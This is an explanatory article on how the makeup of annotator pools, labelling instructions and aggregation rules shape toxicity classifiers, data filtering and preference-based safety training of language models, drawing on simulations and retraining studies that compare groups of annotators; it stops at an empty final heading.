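# How the Choice of Annotators Shapes Toxicity Classifiers and AI Safety Training

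## From an annotator's judgement to a model's decision

A *toxicity classifier* is a model that scores text for how rude, abusive or hateful it is likely to seem to readers. Websites use these scores to moderate comments, and developers of language models use them to clean the text their models train on. Developers also shape what a language model says by asking people which of two responses is less harmful and training the model towards the ones they choose. Both practices rely on *annotators*, people who label or rate text for training or testing a model, and annotators often disagree about what is offensive or unsafe. A developer who hires different annotators may therefore get different labels and end up with a model that deletes different comments or avoids different replies.

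A dataset's *annotator pool* is everyone who supplies its labels. The pool's *composition* is its mix of people by demographic group, belief, language or experience. How much the composition matters depends on what happens to the labels on their way to the finished model. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!", from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), can help trace this process. The study compared its participants' ratings with scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier that will go out of service after 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Every participant who rated the comment found it not at all toxic, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

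### Collecting the labels

Someone first has to choose the texts. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) puts harmful posts at no more than 3% of tweets, so a random sample contains very little abuse. Dataset builders therefore enrich their samples with texts that are more likely to be abusive. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the whole process for a classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Its dataset combines 37,611 random comments, of which 0.9% turned out to be attacks, with 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them, of which 16.9% were attacks. Other builders search for slurs and swear words. Such a search would pick up the running comment because it contains "shit", and would probably also pick up many comments that use the word to insult somebody.

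The next step is to write the instructions, which can greatly affect how much annotators agree. Wulczyn and his co-authors tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and had each group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is what chance would produce, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 with the personal question, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. For the running comment, a guideline that exempts friendly swearing would settle the label as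 non-toxic, while one that bans all profanity would settle it as toxic.

The dataset's builders then recruit annotators. Wulczyn's team used a crowdsourcing site, gave each applicant ten test questions and removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, about 2% of contributors. That left 4,053 annotators "whom we know little about", in the team's words. A later Jigsaw dataset of comments from news sites is much larger. *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.8 million comments in its training portion, usually with up to ten annotators each, and 15.9 million judgements of toxicity from 8,899 people. Each person made an average of nearly 1,800 judgements, so the habits of a fairly small group affect the entire dataset.

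### From ten votes to one decision

*Aggregation* is the rule that turns several annotators' labels on one item into the label used for training. Suppose ten people rate the running comment, and three call it toxic, two call it healthy and five say neither. (These votes are invented; the real participants were unanimous.) A majority vote makes the comment non-toxic. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019), which worked with toxicity labels from the same Wikipedia project, counted a comment as toxic if it had more than two toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. Under that rule, this comment is toxic. A third option is to keep the share of annotators who chose "toxic", here 0.3, as a *soft label*. If the three who objected all belong to one group, a majority vote removes that group's view of the comment from the training data, while a soft label keeps it in proportion to their share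 of the annotators.

The choice also changes what the classifier's score means. Training typically adjusts the classifier to make the cross-entropy small:

H = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is the label and ŷ the score. The loss is smallest when the score equals the label, so if 30% of annotators object to a comment, the best score is 0.3 with soft labels and 0 with majority labels. A classifier trained on soft labels therefore predicts what fraction of annotators would object, as Wulczyn and colleagues explain, and one trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. When they switched their best design from majority to soft labels, the rank correlation between scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and the classifier also became slightly better at predicting the majority label.

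Before a system can act on toxicity scores, someone must set a *threshold*, the value above which it acts. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a Perspective score of 0.8 as meaning that around 80% of users would judge the text toxic. On that interpretation, the running comment should offend about 83 people in 100, but it offended none of those who rated it. The study it comes from treated scores above 0.75 as toxic, which makes the comment a *false positive*, a text that the system flags although it is harmless according to the reference judgement. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns its users that Perspective's standard model would flag a friendly "I f*****g love you man" at the default settings.

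Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false alarms and missed attacks balance. At that threshold, 63% of the comments the classifier flagged were attacks, and it caught 63% of all attacks and flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. All three figures treat the majority judgement of the annotator pool as correct. If the pool as a whole mistakes friendly swearing for abuse, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as having correctly detected an attack, and the error is not counted as a false positive.

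Developers also run this kind of classifier over the web text used to train language models. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Its developers trained a classifier on comments from a Jigsaw dataset and deleted web sentences that scored above a threshold. *Dolma* reports that a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and one of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The lower threshold generally produced better models, but the developers chose the higher one because they needed the tokens. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented multilingual model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages, so whether a document is kept depends on the other documents in its language. Reusing datasets and classifiers extends an annotator pool's influence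 further. The filter in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) was trained on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw datasets, and its developers judged it by how well it matched Perspective.

After a language model is released, a *guard model* may check its prompts and responses against a safety policy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes two guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe text into fourteen categories from the company's usage policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text safe, unsafe or "controversial", with the third label for cases that depend on context or policy. A guard with only two labels has to classify the running comment as either safe or unsafe.

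### Training a language model on judgements of harm

*Harmlessness data* consists of judgements by people or another model about which responses are less harmful. Suppose a user reports a perfect exam result and a language model drafts two replies: the running comment and "Congratulations on a perfect score." Seven of ten annotators pick the second as less harmful.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets it out, annotators rank responses, the developer aggregates the rankings, and a *reward model* learns from them to score any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The usual assumption, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out, is that the chance of an annotator preferring response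 A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B)

A seven-to-three split corresponds to a difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. During reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to where it started.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

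Both methods have the same optimum, where the odds of the polite reply against the sweary one equal the starting odds multiplied by e raised to the power d/β. With β at 1, the multiplier is 7/3, the ratio of the votes. With β at 0.1, it is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but it pushes the odds in the same direction. Although no annotator asked for it, a mild preference in the pool can therefore produce a model that almost never gives the reply preferred by the minority of three.

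### Two readings of disagreement

When ten annotators split seven to three, the three may have made a mistake because they were in a hurry, the guideline was unclear, or they missed that the words were praise. It's also possible that all ten understood the comment but disagree about whether people should talk to strangers like that.

Röttger and colleagues match each reading to an annotation method. In *prescriptive* annotation, all annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and disagreement is a sign that an annotator or the guidelines have failed. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, and the dataset is partly meant to capture their disagreement.

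If disagreement is error, a developer should choose annotators for skill, train them, test them on questions with known answers, and use a majority vote to cancel out the remaining mistakes. The composition of the pool still matters, because mistakes cancel out only when they are independent. If ten annotators all misread a dialect in the same way, their majority vote will be wrong too. On factual questions about harm, Coyne similarly argues that people in the position of those affected can often see harms that outsiders would not anticipate, so a diverse pool is partly a matter of expertise.

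If annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer has to decide whose values the labels should represent, then sample those people without dismissing any for disagreeing with one another. This is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators for each text, and point to a study that had 641 annotators and only 15 texts. Soft labels suit this reading because the aim is to measure the spread of opinion.

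The correct answer could also be whatever the developer thinks. Coyne finds this view in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they set a soft cut-off for annotators at 75% agreement with themselves. A representative pool would be irrelevant for that purpose. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

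Many datasets mix these readings of disagreement. The Wikipedia project screened its annotators as if right answers existed, then trained on soft labels because there might be "no single true class". Error alone is hard to defend as a general explanation, because researchers have found that labels correlate with annotators' beliefs, and random mistakes would not. In the experiment with three sets of instructions, agreement jumped when the guidelines got longer. Longer guidelines would not make careless people careful, so the jump suggests that most of the earlier disagreement came from people applying different standards.

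### Four sources of a skewed model

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) traces biased predictions to the labels, the selection of texts, the way a model represents words, and learning that exaggerates small differences. They complain that researchers study the symptoms of bias more than its origins. For questions about annotators, it helps to regroup these causes into four sources: who gave the labels, what those people were told, how the texts were selected, and what the learning method added through representation and exaggeration. Any of the four could have produced the 0.83.

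The annotators may have disliked swearing more than the participants in the 2021 study did, or they may have been instructed to label profanity as toxic whatever its purpose. Alternatively, they may have judged every comment as those participants would have, but the sample contained "shit" mostly in insults, which made the word a good predictor of abuse. It is also possible that the labels and the sample were both fine and the classifier gave the word more weight than they warranted. Shah and colleagues give an example of this last effect from image captioning, where 58% of the training captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard models predicted women 63% of the time.

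Probing a classifier can show what its scores depend on, but it gives only limited evidence of why. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that Perspective scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21 and the same words with spaces at 0.93. The score clearly depends on recognising a swear word, but that sensitivity could equally have come from strict annotators, strict instructions, an unbalanced sample or a fault in the learning.

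Replacing the annotators helps if the old pool was unusually strict, but does nothing if the sample of texts was lopsided, because the new annotators would also label the insults as insults. The sources also interact. Test questions remove some annotators, and the rest learn from them what the researchers want. Annotators with little guidance rely on their own views, so the composition of the pool probably matters most when instructions are sparse. When guidelines are detailed, whoever writes them makes much of the choice.

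To tell the sources apart, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed. For example, two pools of annotators could label the same texts under the same instructions, and a developer could aggregate each set of labels and train a model on it in the same way. Any difference between the two models beyond the usual variation from run to run would then come from the pools. A study that only compares how often a finished classifier flags two groups' posts can show that a skew exists, but it cannot rule out any of the four explanations.

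## What theory and simulation predict

A theoretical analysis can easily change who annotates while keeping the instructions, texts and learning method the same. Suppose that a mix of tolerant and strict annotators labels the earlier comment, "holy shit, you are perfect!" Tolerant annotators, who are used to friendly swearing, flag it as toxic with probability b, and strict annotators flag it with probability a.

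### One comment and a mixed pool

If tolerant annotators supply a share s of the labels, a randomly chosen annotator flags the comment with probability

q = sb + (1 − s)a

The share s counts labels, not people, so a small group that does much of the work can have a large s.

With many annotators, a soft label ends up close to q. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, every ten percentage points added to the tolerant share lower q by four points. A majority vote responds differently. Three independent annotators produce a toxic majority if all of them flag the comment, which has probability q³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). Adding these gives

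P(majority flags) = 3q² − 2q³

The table works this out for four pools, and extends it to larger panels.

| Tolerant share of pool | One annotator (q) | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | flags |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | flags |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | evenly split |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | does not flag |

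Raising the tolerant share from 10% to 50% lowers q by 0.16 but lowers the chance of a toxic majority label from three annotators by 0.24. With very many annotators, the majority label flips when q crosses one half, which happens at a tolerant share of s = (a − 0.5)/(a − b), or 25% here. A developer worried about disagreement might pay for more labels from the same crowd, which makes the majority label more stable, but it still reflects that particular crowd. In a pool with 10% tolerant annotators, the chance of a toxic label rises from 0.59 with three annotators to 0.66 with eleven and about 0.89 with 101.

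If a and b are equal, then q = sa + (1 − s)a = a, and s drops out. For example, nearly everybody would flag a death threat, so the mix of annotators hardly affects its label. But the two probabilities have to match on each comment. If two groups each flagged 30% of a dataset but flagged different comments, the mix would still affect the labels.

The mix of annotators can also change a soft label without changing the majority label. If strict annotators flag a comment with probability 0.9 and tolerant ones with probability 0.6, the majority of a large panel always flags it, but the soft label can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the mix. Majority labels are therefore most sensitive to the mix when one group's probability of flagging is above 0.5 and the other's is below it.

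### When more annotators help

Annotators may also share a bias, such as reading posts in one dialect as more hostile than similar posts in another. Suppose every annotator independently flags posts in the first dialect with probability 0.6 and posts in the second with probability 0.4. The gap in flagging rates is 0.2 with a single annotator, about 0.3 with a majority vote of three and about 0.5 with a majority vote of eleven.

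*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on this kind of gap. If all annotators lean the same way, the limit grows with the square root of the number of annotators until it reaches 1, and the paper concludes that in small crowds majority voting "acts as a bias accumulator rather than a filter". But the gap itself can still shrink as annotators are added. If annotators flag the two dialects with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is again 0.2 with one annotator, but it falls to 0.19 with three and 0.08 with eleven, because toxic majorities become rarer in both dialects.

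The same paper gives conditions under which larger crowds do help, assuming that every text has a correct label. With enough reliable annotators, the gap between the two groups of texts in the majority labels approaches the gap in the correct labels as the crowd grows. If reliable annotators are right at least 80% of the time on both groups, this is guaranteed when they make up more than 62.5% of the crowd, even if everyone else is always wrong. If they are right only 60% of the time, they have to make up more than 83%. This result is reassuring only if annotators disagree because some are mistaken, not because their values differ.

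In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated two groups with different values. The larger group had 80% of the 150 annotators, and each of the 500 items received five labels. On "divisive" items the two groups had opposite true opinions, and annotators sometimes answered at random. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting and four established statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability still recovered the larger group's opinion but got worse at recovering the smaller group's. Even if nobody answered at random, a majority vote on a divisive item would rarely match the smaller group's opinion, because five annotators from this pool include a majority from that group only about 6% of the time and nobody from it about 33% of the time.

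Ivey and his co-authors also built a method that estimates a separate label for each group. When the groups disagreed on 20% of items and 10% of answers were random, it recovered the smaller group's opinion with 92% accuracy, provided that group made up 30% of annotators and each item had five labels. Matching that accuracy for a group of 10% would take more than fifteen labels per item. The 92% is only 12 percentage points better than assuming the smaller group always agrees with the larger one, which would be right for 80% of items.

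### From skewed pools to trained classifiers

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) went further than the simulation above by training a classifier on simulated labels. They started from 3,000 English-language tweets, each with 15 real judgements of whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. For each tweet they drew 12 of these judgements and calculated the share p of yes answers. They then simulated a population of annotators, half tolerant and half strict. A tolerant annotator flagged the tweet with probability p − β and a strict one with probability p + β, cut off at 0 and 1. They varied the shift β from 5 to 30 percentage points in steps of 5.

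For each β they built three pools, described here by the number of tolerant and strict labels per tweet:

- 6:6, which matches the population
- 6:3, which has too few strict labels
- 9:3, which is more skewed but has as many labels as the 6:6 pool

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on each dataset, using 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They kept the annotators' labels separate, so each tweet appeared in the data nine or twelve times, once per label. For the training loss, this is equivalent to using soft labels. The formula for q therefore predicts that, away from the cut-offs, the average label should be β/3 too low in the 6:3 pool and β/2 too low in the 9:3 pool. At the largest shift, these errors are 10 and 15 percentage points.

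The offensive-language classifiers behaved roughly as the formula suggests. Eckman and colleagues measured *mean calibration bias*, the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the average share of annotators who would flag a tweet:

MCB = |mean(prediction) − mean(p)|

This bias was larger for the two skewed pools than for the 6:6 pool, and it grew with β only for the skewed pools. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of offensive tweets that the classifier catches, fell for all pools as β rose and hardly differed between them.

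Mean calibration bias is a coarse measure because a prediction that is too high for one tweet can cancel one that is too low for another. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described it as an average of tweet-by-tweet errors. The corrected version reports those errors separately, and they follow the pattern of the F1 scores rather than that of the mean bias. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a skewed annotator pool changes how much a classifier flags overall, but it does not show that individual predictions get worse.

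The results for hate speech were unstable. Between shifts of 10 and 20 points, the 6:6 pool had a higher average calibration bias than the skewed pools. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and to their simulation design. Much of it is probably because the simulation cuts off probabilities at zero. If 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and β is 20 points, tolerant annotators flag it with probability 0 and strict ones with probability 0.25. The 6:6 pool then averages 0.125, while the 6:3 pool averages 0.083, which is closer to the original 0.05. If the original shares are the benchmark, as the paper's formula indicates, a skewed pool can look better because of how the simulation generates its labels.

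The researchers repeated the exercise on tweets where between 40% and 60% of the original annotators said yes, so that no probability reached a cut-off. The results for offensive language were much the same. For hate speech, the 6:6 pool now tended to do better than the skewed pools on both measures. These sets were small, with 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

### Why accuracy scores can hide a skewed pool

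F1 and accuracy depend only on whether each prediction falls above or below a threshold. If a skewed annotator pool lowers a comment's score from 0.80 to 0.65, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it, and neither measure changes. Only comments that score close to the threshold are classified differently.

Where comments do switch labels, an average over the whole dataset can make the change look small. Suppose everybody agrees with the classifier on 90% of comments, and the other 10% are like the running comment, which 60% of strict people and 20% of tolerant people would flag. A large panel with 10% tolerant annotators labels all these contested comments toxic, and a large panel with 50% labels them all harmless. If one classifier perfectly reproduces each panel's labels, then in a population that is half tolerant and half strict, the first agrees with 94% of individual judgements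 and the second with 96%. But on the contested comments, the first agrees with 20% of tolerant people and the second with 80%.

This comparison can reveal errors that the usual test would miss, because it uses test labels from the whole population. Test labels usually come from the same pool of annotators as the training labels, and against those each classifier would score 100%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, similarly warns that accuracy against a single ground truth can hide much worse performance for marginalised users.

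There is some evidence of this in real labels. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) uses the Wikipedia toxicity data, which has ten labels for each of about 160,000 comments. After the researchers removed 50 suspected spammers, only 0.09% of the annotators, or about four people, always agreed with the majority. A simple classifier trained on majority labels was 76% accurate against majority labels and 70% against individual ones. Individual labels contain more mistakes, so some of that gap would appear even if all annotators shared the same standards.

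The classifiers predicted the labels of people who usually agreed with the majority more accurately than those of people who often dissented. On a version of the dataset with more contested comments, the researchers trained on individual labels and added the annotators' age, gender and education as inputs. This raised accuracy for frequent dissenters, but overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% measured against majority labels and 70% measured against individual labels.

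A test that measures agreement instead of using test labels can still favor the larger group of annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test swaps one of three human labels on each item for the model's label, then checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. In one simulation, a larger and a smaller group of annotators had different correct labels. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Omar and colleagues recommend testing within each group if the model is meant to represent all of them.

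### Reweighting the labels

Survey researchers face the same problem when too few young people answer a questionnaire, and they correct for it with weights. Eckman and colleagues apply the method to annotation and call their version Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR. Each group gets the weight

w = share of the population / share of the pool

In the 6:3 pool, tolerant annotators supply two thirds of the labels but make up half of the population, so their weight is 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. Strict annotators supply one third, so theirs is 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. PAIR then rounds the weights and copies labels so that each appears as many times as its rounded weight. It copies every strict label once, which gives six tolerant and six strict labels.

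If one of the six tolerant annotators and two of the three strict ones flag a tweet, the raw share of flags is 3/9, or 33%. After the copying it is 5/12, or 42%, the same as the average of the two groups' rates. For offensive language, the calibration bias of classifiers trained on the adjusted data stayed close to that of the 6:6 pool at every β. For hate speech, the correction had no clear benefit on the full set of tweets but looked more promising on the contested ones.

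Copying labels to balance two groups adds no information. If one group supplies six labels and the other three, counting each of the three twice gives twelve labels. When individual labels vary equally in both groups, those twelve estimate the population's view only as precisely as eight independent labels from a balanced pool would. More precision is lost when the pool is more skewed. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) reports a pilot study on Amazon's crowdsourcing site with 117 annotators, of whom 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. Giving each group a third of the total weight would require weights of about 0.5, 1.4 and 3 per annotator. Each political independent would count about six times as much as each Democrat, and there were only about 13 of them, so one careless person could noticeably distort the estimate of that group's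 view.

If nobody from a group is in the pool, the group's pool share is zero and its weight is undefined. Individual comments can have a milder form of this problem. In a pool with 10% tolerant annotators and three labels per comment, 73% of comments have no label from a tolerant annotator to copy. A classifier can partly make up for this by learning from similar comments that do have one. In the PAIR simulation, every tweet had at least three labels from each group, so the problem did not arise.

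The weights must also be based on a characteristic that affects the labels. If tolerance of swearing depends on where people grew up, and the pool has the same mix of backgrounds in every age group, weighting by age does not change q. Developers also need population figures for that characteristic and accurate information about their annotators, who sometimes misreport it.

They also have to decide which population the annotators should represent. Röttger and colleagues point to a project that asked women journalists to annotate harassment aimed at them. Matching annotators to census shares would be wrong for that purpose.

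### What the simulations assume

Eckman and colleagues set the difference between tolerant and strict annotators themselves, so their simulation can show what happens to a classifier if groups differ by 20 points, but not whether any two real groups do. Their simulated annotators are also much simpler than real people. Everyone in a group has the same probability of flagging a given tweet, and the difference between groups is the same for every tweet, except at the cut-offs. They drew each set of simulated labels only once, so the five seeds capture random variation in training but not in the labels.

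Ivey and his co-authors also tested their method on real ratings of offensiveness and politeness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, separating the groups' labels helped classifiers predict how each group would respond. For offensiveness, they found no significant difference between the ways of combining labels, and they suggest that opinions in this dataset did not vary systematically between the groups. When they read the texts, they found that much of the disagreement was about things like encouraging remarks that contained vulgar language. If people disagree about such remarks as much within each demographic group as between groups, then a and b are equal for those groups, and changing the pool's demographic mix would not change the labels.

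## Experiments that retrain classifiers on different groups' labels

In a simulation, the researcher decides how much two groups of annotators differ. To find out whether real groups differ enough to change a classifier, researchers can take comments that both groups have labelled, train one classifier on each group's labels, and test each classifier on both groups' labels. Ideally, the comments, instructions and learning method stay the same throughout.

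### What the design can separate

With two groups, A and B, the experiment produces four scores. S(A, B) is the score of a classifier trained on A's labels and tested on B's. Comparing S(A, B) with S(B, B) shows the effect of the training labels, because both classifiers are tested on B's labels. Comparing S(A, A) with S(A, B) shows whose judgements are easier for the same classifier to predict.

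If the groups apply different standards and the classifiers learn them, each group's own classifier should predict that group best. We can call its average lead over the other group's classifier the *own-group advantage*:

G = ½ {[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]}

Suppose A's labels are simply better training material and raise the score of A's classifier by five points on both tests. The first bracket then rises by five points and the second falls by five, so G does not change. G also stays the same if B's labels are hard for any classifier to predict, because both scores in the second bracket fall by the same amount.

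Researchers can retrain a classifier on each group's labels to see whether the groups' disagreements affect its predictions, while keeping the instructions, texts and learning method the same. Comparing the labels alone shows only that the groups disagree, and testing a finished classifier doesn't keep those other factors the same.

Retraining on different groups' labels still cannot show which characteristic of a group matters, because researchers cannot randomly assign annotators a first language or an age. For example, native and non-native English speakers may also live in different countries. The experiments also compare pools made up entirely of one group, which exaggerates the effect of a realistic change in recruitment. Raising the share of women in a pool from 30% to 50% changes the average label by only a fifth as much as raising it from 0% to 100%.

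### Men's and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, applied this design to the Wikipedia project's toxicity labels, which had ten per comment. They grouped annotators by gender because this let them draw large, equal samples, and they did not aim to reach general conclusions about gender and offence. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random from those given by women, putting each rating back before the next draw, and averaged them. They did the same for men and for a balanced mix. They repeated this process ten times and trained a simple classifier on each of the 30 resulting datasets. The classifiers score a comment by its words and word pairs.

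The table shows how many toxic comments the classifiers caught and how many harmless ones they flagged, depending on whose labels counted as correct. The figures come from the appendix to *Like trainer, like bot?*.

| Training labels | Toxic comments caught (women's labels) | Toxic comments caught (men's labels) | False alarms (women's labels) | False alarms (men's labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
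| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Balanced | 45.2% | 49.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The classifiers were worse at predicting women's judgements than men's, whichever group's labels they were trained on. Switching the training labels from men's to women's changed the share of toxic comments caught by less than one percentage point, while switching the test labels changed it by at least four. Classifiers had an advantage of 0.2 points when they were tested on labels from the same group that had trained them.

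In Binns and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on women's labels missed 57.3% of the comments that women found toxic and 53.3% of those that men found toxic. If these classifiers are unfair to women, it is mainly because they miss more of the comments that women object to. Binns and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on either group's labels could count as unfair to women because they produced more false positives on women's labels. Their figures give this little support, since the false positive rates on women's and men's labels differ by 0.1 percentage points for classifiers trained on women's labels and 0.3 for those trained on men's. The researchers elsewhere describe these rates as similar.

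Women's labels may have been harder to predict because they were noisier. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only 28.6% of the annotators were women, so a typical comment had about three ratings from women and five or six from men. Ten ratings drawn from three women still reflect only three people's opinions, so one unusual rater can noticeably shift the average. Women also rated comments as slightly less toxic on average. If they had reserved the label for the worst comments, classifiers should have caught more of the comments they called toxic, but they caught fewer.

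The classifiers trained on balanced labels caught the largest share of toxic comments in every test, but they also raised the most false alarms. On balanced test labels, they flagged 4.7% of harmless comments, compared with about 2% for the others. At least some of their apparent improvement therefore came from flagging more comments overall.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, found no difference between classifiers trained on men's and women's labels. They used another set of the Wikipedia project's labels, which record whether a comment contains a personal attack, and suggested that this difference in task explained why their result differed from the 2017 study's. But the two results are compatible, because the 2020 test compared training labels, which hardly mattered in 2017 either, while the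 four-point gap in 2017 was between test labels.

### First language, age and education

Al Kuwatly and colleagues also compared annotators by first language, age and education. For each comparison, they kept only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. Of the 115,864 comments, this left between 2,547 (for language) and 8,478 (for age). They then trained 20 classifiers per group using DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. For each classifier, they drew six annotators per comment again.

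The table gives the average F1 scores, with the own-group advantage worked out from them.

| Groups A and B | A's classifier on A's labels | A's classifier on B's labels | B's classifier on A's labels | B's classifier on B's labels | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.859 | 0.004 |
| Native, non-native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.007 |
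| Under 30, over 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.016 |
| High school or less, more than high school | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.008 |

The researchers tested all the classifiers on labels from a mix of both groups to check whether the training labels made a difference. They then calculated how likely it would be to get sets of scores at least this different if the groups were interchangeable. The p-value was 0.83 for gender, 0.001 for language, and below one in a million for age and education.

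A tiny p-value here shows that the gap is larger than the variation from run to run, but not that it would recur with other comments or annotators. Every run used the same comments, with only 509 in the test set for the language comparison, and the 20 draws of annotators came from the same limited set of people.

The most surprising result is that classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' judgements better (F1 of 0.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels did (0.786). Native speakers' labels also raised F1 by 0.046 when the test was native speakers' judgements. Training on the same group's labels as the test used raised F1 by only 0.007 on average. Labels from people with less schooling also produced better classifiers on both groups' tests, as did labels from people over 30.

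Al Kuwatly and her co-authors conclude that native speakers are generally better at recognising personal attacks. That is plausible, since an insult may depend on an idiom. But the same reasoning applied to education would imply that people who stopped at high school are better judges of personal attacks than graduates, which is harder to believe. Something other than skill may explain both differences.

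Mixing the groups did not reliably solve the problem. Classifiers trained on labels from three native and three non-native speakers scored 0.783 on native speakers' labels and 0.778 on non-native speakers' labels, both lower than the scores of classifiers trained only on native speakers' labels. But classifiers trained on a mix of men's and women's labels did slightly better on both groups' labels than classifiers trained on either group's alone.

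### Judgements about fair moderation

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of judgement. They showed annotators pairs of comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned. In one pair, both comments were about Scandinavia, but one praised the election of female leaders and the other praised the election of male leaders. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and guessed how the average American would answer.

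The researchers selected 1,500 pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, paid 1,000 people to label them, and added pairs from an older dataset. They trained classifiers on each group's answers, using 20 random splits of the data. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's accuracy on pairs labelled "unfair" and its accuracy on pairs labelled "not unfair", so guessing scores 50%.

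One study trained classifiers on labels from nine groups of annotators, defined by gender, race, age or politics, and compared each group's classifier with the others in its category. The classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted White annotators' answers better than the one trained on non-White annotators' labels, by 66.5% to 58.1%. It also predicted non-White annotators' answers better, by 58.4% to 55.6%. A group's own classifier predicted its answers best in only three cases: White annotators, people under 38, and Republicans, where the lead was 0.1 points. On average, using a group's own classifier improved predictions by 2.8 points for race and just under one point for age, but made them slightly worse for gender.

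Even so, when Lerner and colleagues tested the classifiers on everybody's answers, the scores differed significantly depending on the gender, race and age of the annotators who had supplied the training labels.

Two features of the study weaken its results as evidence about group standards. The groups did not all label the same pairs, so differences between pairs may account for some of the gaps. The classifiers also learned the annotators' guesses about the average American's answers, because most of the older dataset contained only those guesses. People with different values may make the same guess, and a group's guesses can differ from another group's in the opposite direction to its personal views. Compared with younger annotators, those aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of answering "not unfair" for themselves but 1.27 times the odds of expecting that answer from the average American.

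### Norms, noise or label frequency

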